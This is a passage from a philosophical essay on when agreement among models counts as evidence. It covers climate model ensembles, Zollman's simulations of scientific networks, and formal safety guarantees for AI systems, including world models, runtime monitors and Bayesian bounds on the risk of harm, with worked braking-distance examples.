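Most of the evidence for the auxiliaries that Lloyd discusses concerns small-scale processes such as cloud formation. Modellers can compare a cloud scheme with measurements of moisture or droplet size. Different measurements may support different cloud schemes without settling which is best. Modellers can't leave clouds out, because the simulation would break down and produce no climate.

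Lloyd cites a comparison of 14 models, which ran 58 simulations of the twentieth century. The average of these simulations closely matched the observed warming of about 0.8 °C. Five models also ran 19 simulations with only natural influences, such as volcanoes and changes in the sun, and these failed to reproduce the warming late in the century. Scientists have also found the pattern of warming expected from greenhouse gases, called a fingerprint, in both models and measurements. Greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere above it, whereas a brighter sun would tend to warm both.

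Lloyd thinks all this evidence, together with the models' repeated success, supports the core and ultimately the models' results. But as Lehtinen points out, most of this evidence would count even if there were only one model. Tyndall's experiments would still support the core, and measurements of droplets would still support a cloud scheme. One could also run a single model with and without added greenhouse gases. If only the run with the added gases warmed, that would be a good reason to think the gases caused the warming in that model.

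The argument from the runs without added gases relies on a failure of robustness, since past warming disappears when modellers remove the core. If the warming had remained, the temperature records would have given much less support to the core and so to the prediction. Deriving a result again can therefore weaken the case for it. Lehtinen (2016), in *Allocating confirmation with derivational robustness*, argues that robustness may increase confirmation, make no difference to it or even reduce it, depending on the data and the other results available.

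Lehtinen also rejects part of Lloyd's argument about auxiliaries. He argues that if future warming follows with either of two cloud schemes, the prediction needs neither, so evidence for one of them can't support it. That seems too strict, because the models need some cloud scheme, and the prediction might hold for both of these but fail for a third. Measurements showing that real clouds behave roughly like one of the first two would then be relevant. Lloyd is right to count them, but they are relevant because they rule out the third scheme, not because the other two agree.

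### What a match with the past leaves open

The models' success in reproducing past warming is less impressive if modellers could have obtained it in several ways. Jeffrey Kiehl, a climate scientist whom Lloyd quotes, found in 2007 that models that simulated similar twentieth-century warming differed by a factor of two in the total human influence they included. Models that were more sensitive to that influence tended to include less of it. The total could vary this much because industrial pollution also puts particles into the air that cool the earth, and nobody knew exactly how strong that cooling was.

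Suppose one model warms by 0.4 °C for each extra watt of heating per square metre, and another warms by 0.8 °C. If the first assumes that people have added two watts and the second assumes one, both give 0.8 °C of past warming. If future emissions then add three more watts in both models, the first predicts a further 1.2 °C and the second 2.4 °C. Both models fit the temperature records equally well, so the records support the shared prediction of more warming but can't show which amount is right. Levins had likewise hoped to learn the direction of a change without its size.

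This also limits Lehtinen's argument. A model's results for past and future warming may depend on the same core, but its estimate of the amount of future warming also depends on errors that cancelled out in the past. Those errors may not cancel out again if, for example, governments reduce the pollution that cools the earth while carbon dioxide continues to accumulate.

### Parker on when agreement warrants confidence

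Many climate scientists treat agreement among models as a reason in itself for confidence in a result. Lloyd cites a survey by Zachary Pirtle and colleagues, who found 118 articles in six leading climate journals that relied on such agreement. In *When Climate Models Agree* (2011), the philosopher Wendy Parker asked what would have to be true of an ensemble, a set of models of the same system, for agreement among its models to justify more confidence in a prediction.

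Parker doesn't require any of the models to be true, only adequate for the purpose. A model used to predict whether a region will be drier in 2080 is adequate if that prediction is correct, even if the model gets the amount of rain wrong.

If every model in the ensemble predicts that the region will be drier, and at least one of them is adequate, then it will be drier. This is Orzack and Sober's inference from a set that contains a true model, with adequacy in place of truth. It is easier for a set to contain an adequate model than a true one, but scientists still need a reason other than the models' agreement to think that it does.

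They might appeal to the ensemble's record on similar questions, but thermometers cover only a short period in which carbon dioxide was lower than it will be in 2080, and modellers already knew much of that record when they built their models. They might also argue that the ensemble covers the plausible ways of representing the climate, so one of its members is probably adequate. But ensembles usually contain whatever models are available. Each research group tries to build a good model, and nobody chooses the set to cover the range of possibilities. Lloyd treats the members of these ensembles as randomly chosen experiments, which is hard to justify because, as she acknowledges, the collections are a matter of convenience.

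Agreement among models might raise a prediction's probability even if it doesn't make the prediction probable. But if all the models share a serious error, the increase may be small. For example, if the probability that the models agree is 0.9 when the prediction is true and 0.8 when it is false, their agreement raises a probability of 0.5 only to 0.53. Parker concluded that scientists can't infer from agreement among current models that they should be significantly more confident in a prediction. Her conclusion doesn't affect the physical evidence for greenhouse warming.

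Gluck's *Robustness of Climate Models* treats Parker and Lloyd as describing different kinds of robustness, with complementary insights. This is a fair way to reconcile them, since someone can accept Lloyd's evidence that greenhouse gases cause warming and still share Parker's doubts about regional rainfall forecasts, where the physics is less clear.

Some evidence suggests that ensembles cover the possibilities better than Parker feared. The blog post *Reliability of IPCC AR4 CMIP3 ensemble* (2010) reports that a set of models used for a major international climate assessment in 2007 covered a wide range of physical behaviour, and that the truth seemed to lie towards the centre of their spread. This supported weighting the models equally as a reasonable starting point. But the post acknowledges that the analysis hadn't shown the models' predictions about the future to be good.

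### Shared code and unequal votes

Giving every climate model equal weight is hard to defend if some models are closely related. Research groups often borrow code from one another, or enter several versions of a model in the same comparison. Lehtinen notes that climate models have hundreds of thousands of lines of code, some of it unchanged for decades, so an old mistake could in principle affect many results. Models can also share errors without sharing code. For example, many produce a second band of heavy rain south of the equator in the Pacific that is much stronger than the real one.

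In 2011, Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler compared the errors of 24 climate models and estimated that the ensemble was equivalent to only about eight independent models.

Climate scientists have responded by weighting models. In a scheme that Reto Knutti and others developed, a model's weight is roughly:

performance / (1 + total similarity to the other models)

The better a model matches observations, the higher its performance. Similarity between two models is near 1 if they are almost identical and near 0 if they are very different. Suppose two nearly identical models predict 4 °C of warming and an unrelated one predicts 3 °C. With equal weights, the average is about 3.7 °C. If all three perform equally well, the two nearly identical models each get half the weight of the third, and the average falls to 3.5 °C. If those two also perform only half as well as the third, the average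 falls to about 3.3 °C.

Lukas Brunner and colleagues applied this kind of weighting in 2020 to the newest generation of climate models. In a scenario with very high emissions, it lowered the average projected warming by the end of the century from 4.1 °C to 3.7 °C, because some of the models that projected the most warming had matched past observations poorly. Evidence about the past therefore helped to estimate how much the climate will warm, which the models' agreement that it will warm could not do.

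Weighting models by performance can't correct an error that every model in the ensemble shares. If the same fault halves every model's performance score, all the weights fall by half and the weighted average doesn't change.

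## Robustness analysis as exploration and as a way to find errors

Several philosophers who deny that agreement among models confirms anything still think modellers are right to compare them. Odenbaugh and Alexandrova, for example, regard such comparisons as a way to discover hypotheses. On this view, comparing models suggests what to test and exposes mistakes, so a modeller can learn as much from a result that fails in some models as from one that holds in all of them.

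### Deciding what to test

The philosopher Patrick Forber defended a view of this kind in *Confirmation and Explaining How Possible* (2010). How strongly evidence supports a hypothesis in evolutionary biology depends on which rival hypotheses biologists take seriously, and Forber thinks that explaining how something could have evolved helps to settle which rivals deserve consideration. In his view, robustness analysis narrows the list of possible explanations before testing begins, but doesn't confirm the ones that remain.

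Suppose the prey in a lake have increased from 25 to 35, and an ecologist suspects that a chemical has leaked into the water and is killing the prey, the predators or both. In the equations used earlier, a chemical that kills only prey leaves their equilibrium number at 25, with or without a limit on the prey population. She can drop the explanation that only prey are being killed and spend her money on finding out whether predators are dying.

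Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen list four uses of robustness analysis that don't require agreement between models to be evidence. One is to discover causal hypotheses and state them more precisely, by finding the conditions under which a mechanism works in the models. Another is to understand how much each factor matters. In Schelling's checkerboard model of segregation, for instance, researchers have varied how far residents look when they judge their neighbourhood. The other two are Schupbach's elimination of rival explanations and calibration, in which modellers accept a new modelling technique only if it reproduces a familiar result. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen say calibration has no bearing on how much anyone should believe a hypothesis.

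They also think failing to reproduce a result can be more valuable than succeeding, because a failure may reveal that the result depended on an unnoticed assumption. One of their examples comes from philosophers' models of how scientists learn from each other.

### Zollman's isolated scientists

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007) that a group of scientists can be less likely to find the truth when its members see as many of their colleagues' results as possible.

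He began with four medical researchers who assign probabilities of 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66 to a new treatment being better than the old one. Each uses the treatment she thinks is better, so only the last two try the new one. The new treatment is better, but both of their trials happen to go slightly against it. Each such result has a probability of 0.4 if the new treatment is better and 0.6 if it is worse. When all four researchers see both results, even the most optimistic researcher's probability drops from 0.66 to 0.46, and they all go back to the old treatment. They will never discover their mistake, because they learn nothing about the new treatment by using the old one.

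The chance of two misleading trials is 0.4 × 0.4, or 0.16. If the optimist had seen only her own result, her credence would have dropped to 0.56 and she would have run another trial, which might have corrected the error.

Zollman then simulated groups of various sizes with a model he took from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. The old treatment works half the time. The new one works with probability 0.501, but the scientists know only that the figure is either 0.501 or 0.499. They start with random beliefs. In each round, every scientist gives her preferred treatment to 1,000 patients, looks at her own results and those of the colleagues she is connected to, and updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. A run ends when everyone has abandoned the new treatment or everyone is more than 99.99 percent sure it is better.

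Zollman compared three networks. In a cycle, each scientist sees the results of two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one member connected to everybody, and in a complete network everyone sees everyone's results. He ran 10,000 simulations for each size of group. The cycle found the better treatment most often and the complete network least often. With ten scientists, the cycle succeeded about 97 percent of the time and the complete network about 89 percent. But the complete network was much faster. Zollman also tried every possible network of three to six scientists, and again the sparser ones tended to be slower and more accurate.

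Sparse networks are more accurate because they limit the spread of misleading results. In a complete network, all the scientists see a run of misleading results at once and may all give up on the new treatment. In a cycle, some scientists don't see those results and keep testing the treatment.

Zollman concluded that where accuracy matters above all else, "we should prefer communities made up of more isolated individuals". He added in a footnote that the three networks kept the same order "for any setting of the parameters".

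### Where the effect disappears

A model doesn't always have to be robust to be useful. W. V. Quine argued that words can't acquire meaning unless linguistic conventions already exist, and Brian Skyrms answered with models in which signals acquire meaning through simple learning and evolution. One such model is enough to refute a claim of impossibility. But Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, point out that philosophers have used Zollman's model more ambitiously, to suggest what might happen in real scientific communities. For that purpose, it matters how widely the effect occurs.

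They reran the model with a much wider range of settings, at least 10,000 times for each. The new treatment's success rate went up to 0.7, the groups had between 4 and 100 members, and the number of patients per scientist in each round ranged from one to several thousand. They measured how much more often the cycle succeeded than the complete network:

| What they varied | What they held fixed | The cycle's advantage |
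|---|---|---|
| Success rate of the new treatment | 10 scientists, 1,000 patients each | Under 2 percentage points at 0.51; none from 0.525 upwards |
| Patients per scientist in each round | 10 scientists, success rate of 0.51 | Larger when there are fewer patients |
| Number of scientists | 1,000 patients each, success rate of 0.501 | Strongest in small groups; under 1 point with 100 scientists |

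With 100 scientists, the complete network succeeded in 99.12 percent of runs and the cycle in all of them. But the complete network took 20 rounds on average, and the cycle took 1,977.

The effect fades because better data are less likely to mislead. Suppose five of ten scientists try the new treatment on a total of 5,000 patients. Their pooled results count against the treatment if it works for fewer than half of these patients. This happens about 44 percent of the time if the true success rate is 0.501, but only about 0.02 percent of the time if it is 0.525, so a sparse network then has very few misleading results to keep from spreading.

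Isolation therefore helps only when the problem is hard, either because the treatments are nearly equal, the group is small or each scientist collects little data. Rosenstock and colleagues find it odd to recommend sharing less information exactly when good information is scarce. They would rather have some stubborn scientists who keep testing the less popular treatment, or a rule about how much data a group must collect before it gives up on a treatment.

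They found the same pattern in a related model by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, in which scientists sometimes try the option they think is worse. The cycle did better when scientists did this 5 percent of the time, and the complete network did better at 35 percent. Both differences shrank as the better option became easier to recognize.

It is less clear what this implies about real scientists. The abstract of a 2016 preprint by Rosenstock, O'Connor and Bruner called decreasing connectivity "a robustly poor recommendation". The published article says only that the findings should somewhat reduce confidence that such effects regularly occur in real communities, and it mentions two experiments that found some evidence of a similar effect. This weaker claim is easier to defend because nobody knows how many scientific problems are hard in the relevant sense. Research on a rare disease, with few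 teams and few patients, might be an example.

Suppose a funder thinks there is a 0.5 chance that the model fits the scientists she supports. If isolation helped at every setting, she would think there was a 0.5 chance that it would help them. Once she learns that it helps only with hard problems, and gives theirs a 0.2 chance of being hard enough, her probability that isolation would help them falls to 0.1. But she also knows to find out next how many patients the teams can study and how much the treatments are likely to differ.

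Other researchers changed the structure of the model. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen report that Zollman's finding agrees with several models in which scientists search a landscape of possible solutions. AnneMarie Borg and colleagues failed to reproduce the finding in a simulation where scientists exchange arguments, and traced the failure to assumptions that the earlier models lacked. To find out what kinds of research Zollman's result applies to, Daniel Frey and Dunja Šešelja gave his scientists some inertia, so that they don't drop a theory as soon as its rival looks better.

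In a survey of the field, Zollman (2025) writes that there is no simple relationship between network structure and belief, and that a network's effects depend on the learning problem and on other features of the community. This claim is more modest and better supported than the one in the 2007 footnote.

### Why disagreement can show more than agreement

If one model implies that a poison will increase the prey in a certain lake and another implies that it will reduce them, at least one model is wrong about that lake. A modeller can conclude this without knowing anything about the lake or having any reason to trust either model. If both models imply an increase, they may both be right or both be wrong, so she needs some prior reason to trust them before she can rely on their agreement.

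Disagreement between two models doesn't show which is wrong, and both are wrong if the number of prey stays the same. It also shows an error only if the models are about the same system. Simulations with success rates of 0.501 and 0.6 give different answers about whether isolation helps, but each could be right about a different group of scientists. Together, the simulations can refute a general claim, such as Zollman's claim about any setting of the parameters. A single clear exception would disprove that claim, while thousands of simulations that fit it would not prove it. Rosenstock and colleagues didn't quite find such an exception. They never saw the complete network do better, so the cycle may always have an advantage, even where it is too small for their simulations to detect, though an advantage that small would be a poor reason to keep scientists apart.

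Disagreement is most helpful when the models differ in only one respect. When Rosenstock and colleagues changed only the success rate and the effect vanished, they knew that this change was responsible. It was harder for Borg and colleagues to identify the cause, because their model differed from Zollman's in its whole framework. Agreement provides no such clue, even when an undischarged idealization biases all the models. Machine-learning researchers use disagreement among trained models as a warning signal for similar reasons.

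### Is removing errors a kind of confirmation?

Someone who accepts all this might still deny that robustness analysis should make anyone more confident in a result. Houkes, Šešelja and Vaesen quote a remark by Kuorikoski and colleagues that the method is about "coping with unavoidable falsity rather than finding the truth". A check can also be valuable without raising anyone's confidence. For example, the work on Zollman's model was worth doing even though it lowered confidence in his result.

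Lehtinen gives the opposite answer, since he counts deriving R without a suspect auxiliary assumption as non-empirical confirmation. Plutynski, in *Strategies of Model Building in Population Genetics*, similarly defends Levins by describing robustness analysis as a tool for, "if not confirmation, then something near enough".

Probability theory favours Lehtinen's answer whenever the modeller doesn't know how the check will turn out. Suppose she gives R a probability of 0.6 and thinks there is a 0.7 chance that a second model will agree with her first. If it disagrees, she will lower the probability of R to 0.4. Her present probability has to be the average of the two she might end up with, weighted by how likely each outcome is:

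0.6 = 0.7 × P(R | agreement) + 0.3 × 0.4

So if the models agree, the probability of R must rise to about 0.69. She can't consistently plan to become less confident if they disagree but stay equally confident if they agree, because she would then expect, on average, to end up less confident than she is now.

The same equation explains why we often seem to learn so little from agreement. If she had been 95 percent sure that the second model would agree, its agreement would raise the probability of R only to 0.61, while disagreement would still lower it to 0.4. Modellers who learned the same techniques and chose similar assumptions should usually expect their models to agree.

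McLoone, Orzack and Sober argue that what a model entails is a logical truth, which can't change the probability of anything. A critic who uses this argument to show that agreement between models can't raise confidence in R has to accept that disagreement can't lower it, since it would also be a logical truth that the second model yields the opposite of R. Comparing models could then never give anyone a reason to doubt a result.

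Forber's narrowing of the possibilities raises a similar question. If the ecologist thought the three explanations for her extra prey were equally likely, dropping one increases the probability of each of the others from a third to a half, before she has taken any water samples. Forber could say that the dropped explanation was never a genuine rival, and that the ecologist has only corrected the list she will use to interpret her samples. But she didn't know beforehand that it wasn't a rival, and if she trusts the models enough to drop it, she should be more confident that one of the other two is right.

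Some uses of robustness analysis are separate from confirmation. If modellers would have repaired or discarded a new model had it failed to yield R, its agreement was certain in advance and does not change the probability of R. Another use is discovering hypotheses. A modeller who notices that a second mechanism could produce the same result has a new rival explanation, and she may reasonably become less confident in her original one.

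## What a safety property proved in several world models shows about the world

A modeller who compares models only to find errors doesn't have to decide whether their agreement is evidence about the world, but someone who relies on a safety proof does. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) argue that developers of powerful AI systems should have to give quantitative guarantees of safety, as the makers of aircraft and nuclear power plants do. They think testing alone can't provide these guarantees, because testers may miss a serious failure.

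A world model describes how an AI system's environment responds to its actions. A safety specification states what must not happen, such as a car hitting a pedestrian. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or proves an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't. The guarantee can rest on one world model or several, so an engineer who isn't sure which model is right may try to prove the safety property in every model she has.

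Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) is spending £59 million on a programme of this kind, which Dalrymple directed at first. One of its original aims was to put AI in control of physical systems, with mathematical guarantees. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general AI models had improved so quickly that the programme no longer needed to develop specialized ones. The programme has since moved towards software. ARIA cancelled a second round of funding for physical applications and is giving £22 million to eight cybersecurity projects, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. The new director, Nora Ammann, in a programme thesis also called *Safeguarded AI* (2026), expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, trust will come to depend mainly on the specifications and assumptions behind them. *The Singapore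 Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists world models with formal guarantees as a research goal but describes them as still challenging to construct.

### Three proofs and a wet road

Consider a vehicle that is travelling at 12 m/s and must stop within 20 m. If it brakes as hard as the road allows, its stopping distance is:

d = v² / (2μg)

Here v is the speed, g is 9.81 m/s², and μ is the coefficient of friction, which measures how well the tyres grip. Three engineers each build a model with a different value for μ:

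| Model | Friction (μ) | Stopping distance |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.5 | 14.7 m |
| Second | 0.6 | 12.2 m |
| Third | 0.7 | 10.5 m |

The safety property follows from all three models, with more than 5 m to spare. A computer checking the proofs would find no mistake. But on a wet road with a μ of 0.3, the vehicle takes 24.5 m to stop. All three engineers assumed a dry road, and that assumption is an undischarged idealization. A fourth model with a μ of 0.8 would have given 9.2 m and made the agreement look even stronger.

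In his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds said that people who verify an AI system against a world model have "just moved [the problem] around a bit", because they still have to show that the model matches the real world closely enough. Andrew Dickson's *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* gives the example of the Perseverance Mars lander, whose engineers had a guarantee that its software would run as designed, but not that it would land safely.

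*Micro Neural Policies for Safe Real-Time Robotic Control* (2026) describes a similar gap in a laboratory. Researchers trained controllers to balance a pole on a moving cart and tested only the verified ones on real hardware. One of these kept oscillating, more strongly when it ran at a higher frequency. The oscillation may not have violated the verified property, but the researchers suggest that controllers of this type are especially sensitive to differences between simulation and reality.

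### The premise that links the models to the road

To apply the three proofs to a real vehicle, an engineer needs a linking premise:

*For every behaviour of the real system, at least one of the models allows that behaviour.*

A behaviour is a whole course of events, such as one stop from the moment the driver brakes until the vehicle is still. Let B be the set of behaviours that the real vehicle can show in the conditions the engineer's claim covers. Let M₁, M₂ and M₃ be the sets of behaviours that the three models allow, and let S be the set of safe behaviours. The proofs establish that M₁, M₂ and M₃ all lie inside S. The linking premise is that B lies inside their union. Therefore B lies inside S, so the real vehicle is safe in those conditions.

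Taken literally, the premise is false of these three models even on a dry road. If μ is really 0.55, the vehicle stops in 13.3 m, which none of the models allows. The engineer can fix this with a model that assumes only that μ stays between 0.4 and 1, and lets it vary from moment to moment. The longest stop this model allows is 18.3 m, so she can still prove the property.

The new model is false of any road, since friction doesn't jump randomly between 0.4 and 1. But it includes every stop the vehicle could make on a road with friction of at least 0.4, along with many it never would make. So the linking premise can hold even if all the models are false. The premise also doesn't require any single model to be adequate everywhere, because one might cover tarmac and another gravel.

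*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* uses this point to answer the objection that a model is never the same as the world. For example, a model that implies only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be accurate without being exact. Dalrymple and colleagues likewise want world models to allow at least everything that could happen, where feasible. They would model people the same way, by specifying a range of possible actions and requiring the proof to hold for all of them.

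More cautious assumptions, however, make the property harder to prove. If the engineer lowers the minimum μ to 0.3 to include wet roads, the longest stop becomes 24.5 m and she can no longer prove the property. She could limit the vehicle to 10.8 m/s, which brings the longest stop down to 19.8 m. Or she could make the claim only for dry roads, but then the vehicle needs a way to tell when a road is dry.

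Dalrymple and colleagues also consider the objection that the world may be too complex to model well enough. They reply that an AI system could seriously endanger humanity only if it could reliably carry out complicated plans, which would itself show that accurate world models are possible. This reply isn't fully convincing, because an AI system needs to predict only what matters for its own plan, while the linking premise has to cover everything the system might do and everything that might follow.

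### Evidence for the premise

Control engineers call relations like the linking premise conformance. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, define three versions:

- Reachset conformance: at each moment, the model allows every output that the real system could have at that moment.
- Trace conformance: the model allows every complete sequence of outputs that the real system could produce. For a single model, this is the linking premise.
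- Simulation conformance: the model also has to reproduce the sequence of internal states behind those outputs.

The weakest version is enough to show that the vehicle won't pass the 20 m mark. Suppose μ drops from 0.7 to 0.5 halfway through a stop. A model in which μ can take any value from 0.5 to 0.7 but stays constant during each stop doesn't allow this stop as a whole, but the vehicle's position at each moment is one the model allows at that moment. If the model never allows a position past the 20 m mark, the vehicle won't pass it. A requirement about the order of events, such as slowing down before turning, would need trace conformance.

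*Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (2024) says that engineers can't prove reachset conformance in general, because they can check it only for the samples they have measured. They can still collect good evidence for it. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reachset-Conformant Modeling for Managing Uncertainty in the Development of Cyber-Physical Systems*, collected such evidence for a car's brake system on a test bench. Their method takes a model that predicts a single course of events, adds uncertain quantities to it, and looks for ranges of those quantities just wide enough to cover all the measurements. The resulting model has a statistical guarantee of covering the system's real behaviour. They also prove that connecting such models of separate components produces a model that covers the whole system.

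A guarantee based on measurements is reliable only to the extent that the test conditions match those of later use. Stopping distances measured on a dry track would not support a claim about wet roads. The evidence must also connect the model to the real system. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (Sangeerth, Lavaei and Jagtap, 2026) measures the gap between a simple mathematical model and a detailed simulator. This links one model to another, so a guarantee about the real system would also need evidence that the simulator matches it.

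Engineers can also check the premise while the system is running. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) describes ModelPlex, a method for turning a verified model into a monitor that checks whether events still fit the model. Dalrymple and colleagues would have a self-driving car switch to a backup controller when events stop fitting the model. But if the monitor detects the wet road only when the car is 20 m from a pedestrian and travelling at 12 m/s, no backup controller can stop it in time. The monitor has to detect the rain earlier, so that the car has slowed to 10.8 m/s by that point.

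Doubts about the model should weaken the guarantee. According to a formula from Dalrymple and colleagues, if the model has at most a probability ε of being wrong at each of n steps, the system will meet its specification with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. The proof doesn't establish the value of ε, but if it is 0.001 per step, this minimum probability is 0.90 for 100 steps and only 0.37 for 1,000.

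### A limit on risk when the true theory is on the list

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for a way to limit risk when nobody knows which theory of the world is right. They imagine a committee of wise people whose theories all fit the data equally well, and one member's theory is correct. If each member estimates the probability that some action will cause harm, the average may be too low, because the correct member may be in the minority, but the highest estimate can't be lower than the correct one.

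Real theories aren't all equally plausible, and there is nearly always some far-fetched theory that predicts disaster. Bengio and colleagues therefore give each theory a prior probability, update it as data come in, and ignore theories that have become very improbable. They rank the theories from most to least probable. A theory stays on the list if its probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it. They prove that, with a probability of at least 1 − δ, the following holds at all times:

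true probability of harm ≤ highest probability of harm under any theory still on the list

The condition is that α must be smaller than δ multiplied by the prior probability of the true theory.

For the vehicle, harm could mean failing to stop within 20 m. Suppose there are three theories about the roads it will use:

| Theory | Probability after the data | Chance of failing to stop in time |
|---|---|---|
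| Nearly always dry | 0.90 | 0.001 |
| Sometimes damp | 0.09 | 0.05 |
| Often wet | 0.01 | 0.6 |

The average chance of failure, weighted by the theories' probabilities, is about 0.011. If α is 0.02, the third theory drops off the list and the limit on the risk is 0.05. But this limit holds with 95 percent probability only if the true theory's prior was above 0.4. If its prior was only 0.1, α has to be below 0.005. The third theory then stays on the list, and the limit rises to 0.6. The engineer doesn't know which theory is true, so to be safe she has to choose α to suit the lowest prior she gave any of them.

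This is close to Orzack and Sober's favourable case, in which the doctor knew that one of two diagnoses was correct. Bengio and colleagues assume less, since the true theory can start with a small probability, but it must be on the list. If every theory on the list describes dry roads, the true theory has a prior of zero, so no positive α meets the condition and the limit doesn't apply. More data might not help. Bengio and colleagues note that with independent observations, probability then concentrates on the theories closest to the truth. The closest dry-road theory may still imply that the vehicle always stops in time.

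Their requirement is stricter than the linking premise, because the true theory has to give the right probabilities, while a cautious model only has to allow whatever happens. They list as an open problem how to avoid needing one theory that is right about everything.

The experiment used a simulated game in which an agent chooses among ten actions and an explosion ends the game if the reward is too high. With a very small α, the safety check rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but also few rewards. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. Even a check that used the true theory often failed to prevent an explosion when it allowed actions with up to a 10 percent risk. This isn't surprising, since 25 actions in a row at 10 percent risk each have a 93 percent chance of causing at least one explosion. The agent's list of theories included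 every reward rule the game could use, so the experiment didn't test what happens when the true theory is missing.

### What an engineer could claim about the vehicle

On Weisberg's account, the engineer could claim as a robust theorem that, other things equal, the vehicle will stop from 12 m/s within 20 m if grip limits its braking and μ is at least 0.37. She doesn't need three models to show this, because the formula covers every value of μ, much as Räz's proof covered a whole class of predator-prey equations. To apply the theorem, she has to show that the brakes are strong enough to use all the available grip, and measure μ on the roads where people will drive the vehicle.

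She could vary the auxiliary assumptions to find out what else the result depends on. All three models assume that the brakes work instantly. A delay of half a second adds 6 m, which brings the stopping distance in the first model to 20.7 m. If she has evidence that the delay never exceeds 0.1 seconds and μ never falls below 0.4, the longest stop is 19.5 m, and she can claim that the vehicle is safe throughout those ranges. But she also has to consider the assumptions she hasn't varied, such as that the road is level. On a road that slopes downhill by 5 percent, a vehicle with no delay and a μ of 0.4 needs 21.0 m.

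The three models would yield the safety property whether the real road was wet or dry, so their agreement shouldn't make her any more confident that the vehicle will stop in time. Road tests would be better evidence. Suppose she picks 300 stops at random from normal use, including rainy days, and the vehicle stops within 20 m every time. If it failed in 1 percent of stops or more, it would have less than a 5 percent chance of passing all 300. She could then claim that failures are probably rare in those conditions, though not that they never happen.

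On Schupbach's account, the engineer should look for a rival explanation of why her models agree, such as that they all assume a dry road, and build a model that could rule it out. Her wet-road model gives 24.5 m, which is over the limit, so she can't rule out this rival and has to withdraw any claim that covers wet roads. If the limit had been 30 m, the wet-road model would have met it too, and she could have claimed the result doesn't depend on the road being dry. To claim more, she would need accident records and advice from other engineers to find out what else might go wrong.

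Indirect confirmation would let her learn about fast stops from slow ones, which are safer to test. According to the formula, doubling the speed makes the stopping distance four times as long. If the vehicle stops in 0.9 m from 3 m/s and in 3.7 m from 6 m/s on a dry road, these results support the formula and a μ of about 0.5, and therefore also the prediction that it will stop in 14.7 m from 12 m/s on that road. They don't support any particular stopping distance on a wet road, because that depends on a different value of μ. She would have to repeat the slow tests there. If the vehicle took 6.1 m to stop from 6 m/s, she should expect about 24.5 m from 12 m/s.

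## Agreement among learned world models trained on the same data

The engineer who wrote three braking models could read them and notice that all three assumed a dry road. She couldn't do this with a neural network that had learned to predict stopping distances from recordings, because nobody wrote down its assumptions. Developers who plan with such networks often train several and trust a prediction more when the networks agree. But the networks usually learn from the same recordings, so they may share the same gaps.

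### Planning with an ensemble

A learned world model takes the current state of the environment and a proposed action, and predicts the next state. To make an ensemble, developers train several models with different random starting values, samples of the training recordings or architectures. Their predictions tend to be similar where there were plenty of recordings and to differ where there were few, so developers use the spread of the predictions to measure what the models haven't learned.

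A typical planner works like this:

1. Train several models on recordings of past states, actions and outcomes.
2. From the current state, propose many sequences of actions. Wang (2026), in *Learning from World Feedback*, uses 50 sequences of ten steps each for a simulated robot.
3. Run each sequence through the models, using each predicted state as the input for the next step.
4. Score each sequence by its average predicted reward minus a penalty for disagreement, or by the lowest reward that any member predicts.
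5. Carry out the first action of the best sequence, observe what happens and return to step 2.

Suppose three members predict rewards of 10, 9 and 2 for one plan and 7, 6 and 6 for another. The first plan has the higher average, 7 against 6.3. A planner that ranks plans by their lowest prediction chooses the second, because 6 is more than 2. A planner that subtracts the standard deviation from the average also chooses the second, which scores 5.9 against 3.4.

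RWM-U, a 2025 system for training a four-legged robot inside a learned simulator, subtracts the spread of five predictors' outputs from the reward. Singh (2026) tested its released code in *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale*. Other developers use such disagreement to cut imagined plans short or block actions.

Planning by the worst prediction resembles Bengio and colleagues' limit on risk and, like that limit, does not protect against a danger that no member predicts.

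### Why the members make the same mistakes

Learned world models can agree and still be wrong, most obviously because they share training data. Networks with different random starting weights can all learn the same error from the same recordings, just as two fishery teams can make the same error when they tune their simulations to the same incomplete catch records.

A shared architecture can also cause shared errors. The five predictors in RWM-U share one large network and differ only in a small final part. Singh found that 89 percent of each predictor's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, were identical across the predictors. If the shared network discards some information about the robot, none of the five can use it.

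The training objective can mislead every member too. Each predictor in RWM-U also estimates its own standard deviation, σ, which should be large where the robot's movements are hard to predict. But the program trains the predictors by drawing a random value from each prediction and squaring its distance from the recorded value, y. If μ is the centre of the prediction, the expected penalty is:

(μ − y)² + σ²

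This is always smallest when σ is zero, however unpredictable the robot is. All five members therefore learn to understate this kind of uncertainty, and different random starts don't prevent this. RWM-U doesn't use these estimates in its penalty, but a developer who relied on them would see five members agree because they share a mistake caused by one line of the training code.

### The effective number of models

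Suppose that each of n models has errors with variance s², and that the errors of any two models have a correlation of ρ. The variance of their average error is then s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. With m independent models it would be s²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of models:

m = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Ten models with ρ = 0.5 count as 10/5.5, or about 1.8, independent models. A hundred count as about 1.98, and adding more can never raise the number above 1/ρ, which is 2.

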